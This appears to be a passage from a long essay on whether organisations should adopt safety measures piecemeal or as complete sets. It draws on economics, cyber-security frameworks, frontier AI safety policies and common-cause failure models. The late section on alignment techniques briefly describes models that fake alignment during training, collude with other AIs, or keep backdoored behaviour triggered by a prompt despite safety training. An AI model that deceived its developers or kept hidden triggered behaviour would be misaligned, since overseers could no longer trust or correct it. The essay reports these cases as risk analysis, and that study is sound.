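A company can sensibly require a complete safety case before it starts a dangerous activity and still expect each measure to be useful if another fails. When the possible harm is very large, a developer who cannot show that the risk is below the limit should not release the model, even if its safeguards would stop 62.5% of attackers. But if the assistant is already in use when the bans stop working, switching off the other safeguards because the safety case has failed would let all 40 attackers through instead of 15.

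A company that cannot afford every measure in the argument can sometimes change the activity so that it needs fewer. In the example, the developer has to defend its safeguards only because the model can give dangerous help. If the model couldn't, evaluations of its abilities could support the argument without the safeguards. On a smaller scale, a company with no night shift could run its AI agent only during office hours, when someone is there to answer an alert.

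## Third position: a partial set can be worse than none

A company that saves every conversation between its chatbot and its customers can search them for signs of misuse. But if it hasn't restricted who can read the archive, it has also made its customers' secrets easier to steal by storing them in one place. If, to use invented numbers, the searches prevent £200,000 of harm a year and the unprotected archive adds £300,000 of expected harm, the company would be safer saving nothing.

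If the company expected £1 million of harm a year before it started the archive, R for the archive is −0.1. With access properly restricted, R would be close to 0.2. The second position is true if R is merely near zero for an incomplete set, but the third is true only if R is negative. Many arguments for the third position show only that a measure helps less than it appears to, and such a measure may still be worth buying if it is cheap.

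Partial adoption has sometimes caused harm. An AI company that tests a model's hacking ability without secure isolation can cause the kind of break-in it wanted to predict, as happened in 2026. Pupils in a cut-price literacy programme did worse on some writing tests than pupils with no programme. Economists, traffic researchers and critics of AI companies have offered explanations that might apply to such cases, but some of these predict a smaller benefit rather than harm.

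### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for working as well as possible, meeting another of them may leave people worse off than before. If there are ten conditions and one cannot be met, for example, it can be a mistake to meet the other nine.

Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three goods, say bread, cheese and fish, that cost the same to produce and that consumers value equally. The government cannot remove a 10% tax on cheese, but it can change the tax on fish. Lipsey calculates that abolishing any fish tax of up to 9.6% makes people worse off, even though the economy would be at its best with no taxes at all. If the cheese tax is 100%, the same is true of any fish tax up to 61%.

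The cheese tax pushes shoppers towards bread and fish, so they buy less cheese than they would if prices reflected costs. Abolishing the fish tax pushes them further from cheese. The best fish tax, about 4.6%, corrects part of the imbalance between cheese and fish and creates a smaller one between fish and bread.

The chatbot archive is a similar case. A company that can control access to the archive might do best to keep each conversation for a year. If it can't control access, it might do best to keep each one for a week, even though a longer record is better for finding misuse.

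Wiens (2019) points out in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the proof applies to maximising anything. He quotes an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin. A buyer's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. A new silver Ford has two of the three features the buyer wanted, yet the buyer may still prefer a year-old black Mercedes, which has none of them.

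Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows that meeting another condition can do harm, but not that it usually does. Wiens adds that only some kinds of obstacle create the problem. A small budget need not be one of them. If a company can adjust each measure by small amounts, its best plan at any budget is to spend until the last pound on each measure prevents the same amount of harm. The theorem becomes relevant when something holds one measure at the wrong level, such as a supplier that won't let its customers restrict an AI agent's permissions.

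Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that a government that knows too little to work out the second-best policy should follow the ideal rule in each market. He assumed that each further step away from the best policy does more damage than the last. If the government doesn't know in which direction the best policy lies, a step either way from the ideal rule could lose more than it could gain, so the government should keep to the rule.

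Lipsey replied that real governments don't start from the ideal rule. By Ng's reasoning, a government with a 7% tax on fish should keep it at 7%, so the argument would justify whatever policy is already in place. Lipsey also rejected the assumption that damage keeps accelerating, because a high enough tax on peanuts would then reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. He concluded that there is no general presumption in favour of any policy, including leaving things alone.

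A manager therefore can't cite the theorem to refuse a safety measure without looking at how that measure would work in the company. Checking this is often easier than it sounds. Lipsey notes that many practical decisions have much narrower aims than the welfare of a whole community, such as cutting pollution by a given amount at the lowest cost. For example, an engineer can check whether read-only access to one database opens any new route to harm without studying all the company's other measures.

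The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which getting closer to the ideal plausibly does help. If people describe their options by the things they value for their own sake, and more of each is always better, the achievable option closest to the ideal is best. A list of safety measures doesn't fit that description, because nobody values an archive of chatbot conversations for its own sake. Fewer accidents would, so a company should judge how close it is to the ideal by the harm it prevents, not by the number of measures it has.

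### A weak rule that lowers safety

A measure can also do harm by giving someone else a reason to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with two firms. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as health care.

First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety, which may apply to the generalist's model, the finished product or both. The generalist then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add. Finally, the two firms share the product's revenue. If either firm refuses to take part, neither earns anything.

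The safety half of their simplest example is short enough to work through by hand. Let b₀ be the level of safety the generalist reaches and b₁ the level of the finished product. Each unit of safety in the product earns one unit of revenue, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. The profits from safety are

Generalist: b₁/2 − b₀²

Specialist: b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)²

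With no regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the generalist has done, because safety beyond that point costs the specialist more than it earns. The generalist also adds 0.25, for the same reason, and the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each firm makes 0.1875 from safety.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4 in the finished product, which the product already exceeds, and nothing from the generalist. If the generalist does nothing, the specialist has to add all 0.4 to be allowed to sell. The generalist then makes 0.2 with no safety costs, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before, so it stops investing in safety and the product's safety level falls to 0.4. The specialist's profit from safety falls to 0.04, but it still takes part because that is better than earning nothing.

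| Minimum for the finished product | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The generalist does better by doing nothing once half the minimum exceeds 0.1875, which happens when the minimum is above 0.375. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore makes the product less safe. A minimum of 0.3 is too low for the generalist to rely on. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety, although the specialist does all the work.

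Laufer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a minimum just below the unregulated level can always backfire. Their proof covers one generalist and one specialist with quadratic costs like those above, revenue that rises in proportion to safety and performance, and a fixed split of the revenue. Both firms must also be willing to invest in safety and performance without regulation. This condition holds if work on safety makes performance cheaper or has no effect on its cost, and it can still hold if safety makes performance somewhat more expensive. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms could negotiate the split, and found cases of backfiring under all three bargaining rules they tried.

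In the model, a rule that covers both firms can avoid the problem. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and 1.0 in the finished product, safety doubles and each firm's profit from safety rises to 0.25. Neither firm could get this result through a promise alone, because once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that serves several competing firms and negotiates a fee with each. In this model, a minimum safety level does not backfire. It has no effect if it is below the level the market would reach anyway, and it raises safety if it is higher. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simpler costs. The earlier model also leaves out competition and does not model bargaining directly.

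The effect of a partial set seems to depend mainly on how the downstream firm responds to the provider. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream firm (the "specialist") adds 0.25 however little the provider (the "generalist") has done, so a provider that cuts its investment gets a less safe product unless a rule forces the downstream firm to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, each downstream firm has its own safety target and adds to the provider's work until it reaches that target, even without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

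In Tsoy's model, firms also spend less on safety when the provider spends more. Their cuts can cancel the benefit of the provider's extra work but don't reduce total safety. The two models therefore differ on whether this kind of free-riding causes net harm or only wastes some of the effort. Both are theoretical and assume that firms obey the rules, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophic risks.

A company that adapts a model bought from a supplier resembles the specialist, and it has good reason to ask what the supplier tested. The result applies only by analogy inside one organisation. If a company requires its product team to test every model before launch but requires nothing of its research team, the researchers might stop running their own tests, since the product team now has to catch any problem. But colleagues don't usually split revenue by contract, and a director who notices the change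 can give orders to both teams.

### People who feel protected

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring safety equipment in cars had not reduced road deaths. He thought drivers who felt safer took more risks, which cancelled the equipment's benefit. He found some evidence that the rules had saved people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. For example, drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. The geographer John Adams compared people to thermostats because he thought they adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept.

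Let s be the share of harm a measure removes if nobody changes their behaviour, and g the resulting increase in risky activity. Harm, as a multiple of what it was before the measure, is then

H = (1 − s)(1 + g)

The measure does net harm if H is above 1, that is, if g is greater than s/(1 − s). An increase in risky activity therefore cancels a weak version of a measure much more easily than a strong one. If a measure removes half the harm, people have to more than double their risky activity before they are worse off, but if it removes only 10%, an increase of just over 11% is enough.

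Even a perfect thermostat would only bring H back to 1. Similarly, Peltzman claimed that the rules had left total deaths unchanged, not that they had increased them. Later research has generally found a much smaller effect. Risk compensation usually offsets a small part of a safety measure's benefit, though it may sometimes outweigh the benefit. It is one possible reason some condom distribution programmes failed to reverse the spread of HIV.

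An AI company might add a filter that stops half of its chatbot's harmful answers, feel safer, and offer the chatbot to 20% more people. Harm would then fall by 40% instead of 50%. So for most measures, we should expect risk compensation to reduce the benefit somewhat. The pedestrian example is a reason to check who benefits as well, because a company can use a measure that protects its own customers to justify taking more risk with other people.

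### False assurance

Most drivers know roughly what a seat belt does, but few people know how much an AI evaluation can miss. A clean result may therefore make people less careful than they should be.

Suppose AI companies test 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. The test catches five, and the companies cancel them. Their managers believe the test catches nine in ten dangerous models, so they release the other 95 models to three times as many people as they would have without a test. They expect harm to fall from ten units to three. But five dangerous models get through, each with three times as many users, and harm rises to 15. If the managers had known that the test caught only half, they would have had a clear reason not to expand so far.

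False assurance can therefore cause net harm even when the test is useful, if people overestimate the test and act on that mistake. If the managers had expanded the releases by 20%, harm would have fallen from ten units to six despite their false belief.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think that current AI safety practice encourages this kind of mistake. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which discusses military uses of AI, they argue that AI companies have borrowed the language of safety engineering for weaker practices. In engineering, a safety case has to meet a risk threshold set beforehand, and the threshold can be precise. Engineers grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed. Systems at the lowest grade fail between one time in 10 and one in 100, and those at the highest fail between one time in 10,000 and one in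 100,000.

Khlaaf and West contrast this with AI companies' claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", which include no number and no definition of catastrophe. They also object to general tests. An aviation authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they see no reason to expect a model's score on puzzles to show how it would perform in military command. The familiar terms may mislead the people responsible for managing risk, who could then approve systems with "only a veneer of safety".

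The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues partly addresses this criticism by comparing an estimated risk with a stated limit. But the developer chooses that limit, whereas Khlaaf and West want society to decide through democratic debate how much risk is acceptable.

Their argument makes false assurance plausible, but whether it causes net harm depends on what officials would have done without the evaluations. If they would otherwise have required stricter engineering tests, the weak evaluations made things worse. If they would have bought the system untested, even a weak evaluation might have caught a problem.

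Defenders of partial measures can reply that publishing one measure creates pressure to adopt the rest. Customers and journalists who examine a company's published evaluations may ask why it has published nothing about monitoring. Its competitors' customers may start asking for evaluations too.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models a similar pressure mathematically. In each round, a user meets a developer who has either paid extra to make a safe product or saved the money. The media investigate developers' safety practices and report to users, who decide whether to adopt the product. Users pay for the investigation, directly or indirectly. If enough users act on the reports, a developer who doesn't pay for safety loses customers.

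This pressure depends on users being able to tell a safe product from one that only looks safe. If journalists report a two-day test as proof of safety, the developer has less reason to run a longer one. The developer can make that mistake less likely by publishing what it did not test. A user who reads "we tested the chatbot's answers for two days and did not test the agent" has little reason to assume the product is safe, and knows to ask about the agent.

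## Fourth position: adopt a small core whole, then extend it

Suppose a company can afford two of four safety measures this year. Logging its AI agent's actions and paying an engineer to watch the logs would together prevent 30% of its expected harm. Testing each new model and enforcing a rule against releasing models that fail would together prevent another 30%. In this simplified example, neither measure in a pair prevents any harm without the other. If the company pays for logging and testing, it gets no protection. If it pays for logging and the engineer, it prevents 30% of the harm this year and can add the other pair next year.

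Many standards bodies give similar advice. They sort measures into tiers and tell organisations to complete one tier before starting the next. They allow for complements within a tier, but treat each completed tier as worth having even if the organisation stops there.

This approach works only if whoever draws up the tiers puts interdependent measures in the same tier. If a tier includes the logs but not the engineer, a company can complete it and still lack the engineer the logs depend on.

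### The first 56 of 153 safeguards

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit, publishes a list of 153 cyber-security safeguards. According to CIS's *Essential Cyber Hygiene*, organisations using the list kept asking what to do first, so CIS sorted the safeguards into three "implementation groups" by difficulty and cost.

The first group has 56 safeguards, just over a third of the list. It includes keeping an inventory of computers and accounts, installing updates, making backups and naming someone to manage incidents. CIS chose safeguards that a small or medium-sized company could carry out with little expertise and ordinary commercial software, and that would stop attacks not aimed at anyone in particular. It assumes the company holds mainly employee and financial records and can tolerate little downtime.

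CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model* explains that security experts update the list using published summaries of recent attacks and their own experience defending networks.

A small company can postpone most monitoring of its network, as well as penetration tests, in which it pays specialists to try to break in. The second group adds 74 safeguards for organisations whose departments face different risks. According to CIS, the third adds 23 for organisations that have security specialists and must protect confidential data from sophisticated attackers. CIS expects even the largest organisation to complete the first group.

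These are sensible reasons for doing the 56 first, but they aren't evidence that the 56 depend on one another. CIS chose them largely because they are cheap, manageable and useful against common attacks, which is close to what the first position recommends. A company that has finished 50 of them may already have most of the benefit.

The grouping also separates some measures that depend on one another. CIS puts log collection in the first group but regular log review in the second. Investigators can still use unread logs after a break-in, but a company that stops at the first group shouldn't count on its logs to reveal an intruder.

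### One level across all eight strategies

Australia's Essential Eight is a much shorter list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that advises the government on cyber security, chose eight strategies:

- updating applications
- updating operating systems
- multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- restricting administrators' privileges
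- allowing only approved software to run
- restricting macros, the small programs inside Microsoft Office files
- disabling risky features in applications such as web browsers
- regular backups

ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, last updated in 2023) sets levels from Zero to Three for each strategy and matches them to attackers' skill and persistence. Level One is meant to counter attackers who use widely available tools against any victim they can find, Level Two those who spend somewhat more time on a target, and Level Three those who adapt their methods to a particular organisation. ASD suggests that Level One may suit small and medium-sized companies.

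At Level One, an organisation fixes critical flaws in its online services within 48 hours, requires multi-factor authentication for services that hold sensitive data, and practises restoring its backups. It can leave stricter versions of these measures for later. For example, it doesn't have to scan every minor application for missing updates until Level Two.

Since 2021, the rule has been that organisations should bring all eight strategies to the same level before moving up. Before then, they worked on each strategy separately, and some spent heavily on a few while neglecting the rest, according to ASD's *Essential Eight Maturity Model FAQ* (2021). Now an organisation's overall level is that of its weakest strategy. If it leaves out a strategy it could have adopted, ASD will generally rate the whole organisation at Level Zero.

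This makes sense for strategies that each block a different way in, such as updating software and checking users' identities. It makes less sense for backups, which help an organisation recover whichever way the attacker got in. An organisation with good backups and no multi-factor authentication may be at Level Zero, but it can still restore its files.

An organisation following this rule can still replace a requirement with another measure that gives equivalent protection, although accepting the risk or buying insurance doesn't count. It can also adopt part of a higher level early if that saves money. A company aiming for Level Three might buy security keys straight away rather than buy password tokens for Level Two and replace them later.

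### How many organisations finish the core

Since July 2022, the Australian government has required its departments and many of its agencies to reach at least Level Two in all eight strategies. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) found that 22% of entities had done so, based mainly on a survey that 94% of federal entities answered. The 22% figure includes entities that the requirement doesn't cover.

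Entities did much better on individual strategies. For each of seven of the eight strategies, at least 46% of entities had reached Level Two. Multi-factor authentication was the exception, at 34%, while restrictions on Office macros reached 81%, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. Fifty-nine percent of entities said old technology affected their ability to carry out the Essential Eight.

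If an entity's level on one strategy were independent of its level on the others, fewer than 8% of entities would have had all eight at Level Two. The actual figure is almost three times as high, so entities that do well on one strategy tend to do well on others. These entities may also have bigger budgets or better managers, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in their safety comes from completing the core.

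The requirements also change. The share at Level Two fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024, mainly because ASD had made the level harder to reach. According to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, Chris Horlyck of ASD acknowledged that such changes could make organisations' security appear to have deteriorated when it hadn't.

In October 2026, ASD launched a successor to the Essential Eight, ASD Essentials, and the two will run side by side during a transition period. Organisations will report on each area separately, with evidence such as independent tests and simulated exercises, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. There is no overall rating. ASD still tells organisations to start with the services that check users' identities and the devices that connect their networks to the internet.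 But it says reaching a phase "describes implementation scope, not how secure the organisation is".

ASD has therefore kept a recommended order but dropped the rule that the weakest strategy determines the overall score. An organisation with good backups and poor login security will be able to report both.

### Aviation's four phases

Airlines have introduced safety measures in a different kind of order. An airline's safety management system is its routines for finding hazards, judging their severity, acting on them and checking whether the action worked. The third edition of the *Safety Management Manual* (2013), from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, described introducing such a system in four phases over about five years.

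In the first phase, the airline names a senior executive who is accountable for the system, compares its existing practices with the system's requirements, and writes a plan. In the second, it sets its safety policy, assigns responsibilities and coordinates its emergency plans. In the third, it introduces formal hazard reporting and risk assessment. In the fourth, it extends data collection to less serious events and adds audits of the system itself.

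The early phases prepare for the later ones and may prevent few accidents by themselves. A mechanic's report of a worn part does little good if nobody has the authority to ground the aircraft, so it is reasonable to decide who has that authority before collecting more reports.

Airlines can wait because they already have certified aircraft, trained crews and maintenance rules. A new AI company usually has no such protection, so it shouldn't spend two years on policies and responsibilities before it restricts what its coding assistant can do.

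### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The best-known outcome figure for such a core comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme the UK government launched in 2014. Its basic certificate requires all five of the scheme's technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access control and malware protection. An organisation can postpone the hands-on technical audit, which only the higher certificate requires.

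The government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This is some evidence that the controls work, but organisations choose whether to apply for certification, just as the steel plants chose their own practices, and careful ones may be more likely to apply. Suppose careful organisations make one claim a year per 100 and careless ones make 12, whether or not they are certified. If only the careful ones apply, the certified group will make 92% fewer claims even though certification has changed nothing.

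Claims are also an imperfect measure of harm. Small British organisations can receive cyber insurance with their certificate, and some may forget they have it or decide that a small loss isn't worth claiming for.

The government has an interest in promoting its own scheme. The claims data come from insurers, which may gain customers if certification becomes more common. But an insurer that overestimates the benefit will charge too little and lose money, so it also has a reason to be accurate.

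Even if certification caused the whole reduction, the figure wouldn't show that an organisation needs all five controls. Some uncertified companies have three or four of them. To find out whether the core has to be complete, researchers would need to compare companies that have four controls with similar companies that have five.

### Tiers for increasingly capable AI

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Many of these frameworks also use tiers, extending the if-then commitments described earlier into a series of levels, each with more protection than the last.

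The size of the required set therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, so a company with a modest model can justify a small core. A company that can't afford the next tier of measures should stop making its models more capable before they require that tier.

This keeps people safe only if the measures in each tier are strong enough for the models in that tier. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, assessed how well twelve companies had argued that their measures were strong enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each company's framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

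They looked for a chain of reasoning in each framework. The company should say how much risk it will accept, which model abilities trigger extra protection, how well that protection must work, and why that would keep the risk within the limit.

Companies rarely took the last step. None proved that its security or its safeguards against misuse were sufficient for its own thresholds. A broader criterion was whether companies had justified the level of protection they matched to each level of danger. Google DeepMind scored highest on it, at 50%, for explaining some of its security levels by the threats they were meant to stop. Six of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

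No company set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without such a standard, an outsider can check that a filter exists but not whether it is good enough for the tier.

The upper tiers were often the vaguest. Anthropic described its safeguards in detail for its second safety level but gave only general goals for the third. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, defined safeguards for three levels but not the fourth. Developers may reasonably not yet know how to protect a model that doesn't exist. But a framework that leaves the next tier vague can't show in advance that the company will be able to afford that tier, or even build it.

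Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best answer any of the twelve had given on each criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues calculated these scores as weighted averages, so a strong area can make up for a weak one. Under the Essential Eight's rule, the weakest area would set the score:

| Company | Average of four areas | Weakest area |
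|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |

Anthropic leads on the average and OpenAI on the weakest area, so the ranking of frameworks depends on whether strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. Neither column measures how safe the companies are. The 54% figure has a similar problem, because one company's danger thresholds might not fit another's safeguards, and a framework assembled from the best parts of twelve might not work as a whole.

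Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, so a company could lose marks for good practices it hadn't published or gain them for promises it didn't keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect. The standard was also deliberately demanding for such a young industry. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, although the researchers disclosed this and published the reasons for every score.

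An outside auditor could check whether a company does what it has written. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels aren't feasible yet.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. The second level gives them more confidence because they can see confidential information and look more broadly at the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that even rigorous tests of a model can't settle every claim about safety, because risk also depends on the company's hardware and how its managers make decisions. A good result at the first level may therefore reveal little about how a company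 uses unreleased models internally.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

A tiered framework also needs a rule for what happens when the next tier isn't ready. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had no clear, binding commitment to stop. Anthropic was one of the four highest scorers on this point, at 50%, because version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

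Even that version allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, too late for the assessment. Anthropic rewrote the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

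A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops and an equally capable, less careful one carries on, the pause may do little for public safety. But the old pledge made the tiers a sequence. Under the new policy, if competitors are close behind, Anthropic could develop a model that needs the next tier of protection before that protection is ready. The company would then have only some of the measures at a level where its earlier policy had called for all of them.

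### When the standard core is the wrong one

A standard core is designed for a typical organisation, and it may leave out the measure that a particular company needs most.

Suppose stolen passwords, unpatched software and other common problems cause 90% of the expected harm at a typical small company. A core that prevents 60% of the harm from these problems reduces the total by 54%. Another company of the same size lets an AI agent make payments, and the agent's mistakes cause half of its expected harm. If common problems cause the other half, the same core reduces the total by only 30%. A payment limit that prevents 80% of the harm from the agent's mistakes would reduce the total by 40%, and it might cost almost nothing.

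Standards bodies can reply that they never meant the core to be enough for everyone. ASD calls the Essential Eight a minimum and tells organisations to add other measures where their circumstances require it. It warns that it designed the eight for internet-connected office networks, and that other measures may suit industrial equipment or mobile devices better. Horlyck told iTnews that AI agents raise distinct questions about identity and access, and that ASD might give them a separate chapter in its new framework.

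A common core also spares small companies the difficult work of identifying their own main risks. A company with no security staff may do this worse than experts who have studied hundreds of attacks. Attackers who use common tools often look for any victim with a common weakness, so measures that protect the average company from them will probably protect a small one too.

That second reply is weaker for AI accidents, because the harm an AI agent can do depends on what the company has connected it to. One company's agent drafts marketing emails, while another's can delete medical records. If both companies followed a list based on the average of the two, the first could spend too much and the second could be left exposed.

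Advice to add measures to the core doesn't help a company that has spent its whole budget on the core. The company with the payment agent should set the payment limit first, even if this delays part of the standard core and means the company goes without a certificate. It can save money by leaving out measures for systems it doesn't have, such as macro restrictions if nobody there uses Microsoft Office.

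## Do the affordable measures fail together?

Suppose the company with the payment agent can afford one engineer. She approves the agent's larger payments, reads its logs every morning and leads the response when something goes wrong. The company counts these as three safety measures, but all three stop when she is ill.

The first position depends on affordable measures rarely failing together, because its arithmetic assumes independent failures. If cheap measures tend to fail on the same occasions, an organisation that buys five of them may get little more protection than it would from one, and the measure it couldn't afford may be the only one that would have worked on those occasions.

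### Ten layers or one

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate the two extremes. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

Most real measures lie somewhere between. For any two,

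P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

A manager comparing products usually sees only how often each one fails overall. Suppose a company has a filter that misses 10% of harmful requests, and it can afford one more. One candidate also misses 10%, but it misses 80% of the harmful requests that get past the existing filter, so 8% of all harmful requests get past both. Another candidate misses 30%, but its mistakes are independent of the existing filter's, so only 3% get past both, which makes it the better purchase despite its higher overall failure rate.

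Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for research, which they think should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that have the same weaknesses as the rest.

### The cheap ways to align a model

They then look for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI models act as intended:

- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer
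- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating, following written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to ideas such as honesty
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals
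- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger system on the results

The table gives their judgement of whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. "Cost" means developers may refuse to use the technique because it is too expensive or reduces performance. "Capability" covers very high abilities and sudden jumps in ability. "Deception" means that, early in training, a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals. "Spillover" means emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. "Checking" means judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, and "generalisation" means good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

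| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion between AIs | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
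| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques at the top are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. They also share almost all their weaknesses. A developer who already uses human feedback covers no further conditions in the table by adding the other two.

Representation engineering would be a better second choice. It is also fairly cheap, and together with human feedback it leaves only deception and generalisation uncovered. Cheap techniques therefore don't have to fail together, though a developer who adds whatever is easiest will probably end up with several that do. Dung and Mai prefer to combine representation engineering with debate, which leaves only generalisation uncovered, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. The two most expensive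 techniques have few weaknesses besides their cost, and might suit a publicly funded project better than a company competing with rivals.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry that cheap techniques fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which models behaved badly only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks could all fail to remove the behaviour, even in combination. But a study of one hidden behaviour can't show how often these techniques fail together in ordinary use.

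The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and their discussion doesn't always match the table. For example, they discuss deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, although the table marks neither as a problem for it. A "yes" means only that the technique has more than a negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques with a "yes" in the same column won't necessarily fail together. The table also gives likely and unlikely conditions the same weight.

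Dung and Mai's paper, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, leaves out evaluations, monitoring and governance, which is its most important gap for a company with a limited budget. Dung and Mai expect these measures to be useful additions because they work so differently from training. A company that buys its model from a supplier can't choose between training techniques, but it could draw up its own table, with its measures down the side and conditions such as "the engineer is ill" or "the cloud account is locked" along the top.

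### Putting a number on shared failures

When several protections fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists heat, contamination, bad calibration and poor maintenance as possible causes. The nuclear industry led the study of these failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guidance on modelling them to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

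The beta-factor model divides a layer's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from causes that hit every layer at once, and the rest happen independently. If each of n layers fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If two layers each fail one time in ten and β is also 0.1, the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each layer also has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 chance of failing by itself, so the chance that both do is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. The total chance that both layers fail is therefore 0.0181, compared with 0.01 if all the failures were independent.

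| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

The second layer is still worth buying, since it removes about four fifths of the remaining risk. But the risk never falls below βp, here 1%, however many layers the organisation adds. An organisation with two such layers is therefore not much worse off than one with ten. The richer organisation's mistake is more dangerous, because it may believe its risk is one in ten billion when it is one in a hundred.

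After the third layer, spending money on making the layers less alike reduces risk more than adding another layer. A fourth layer reduces the risk from 1.07% to 1.01%, whereas halving β reduces it to 0.59%. The company with one engineer could make its layers less alike by teaching a colleague to answer alerts, which costs much less than another monitoring product.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every layer. Flu, for example, stops the engineer but not an automatic payment limit. Engineers usually estimate β from records of past failures, and these are scarce even for ordinary software. Nobody knows β for a pair of AI safeguards, though some of the incidents at AI companies in 2026 involved shared weaknesses.

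### When the budget is the shared cause

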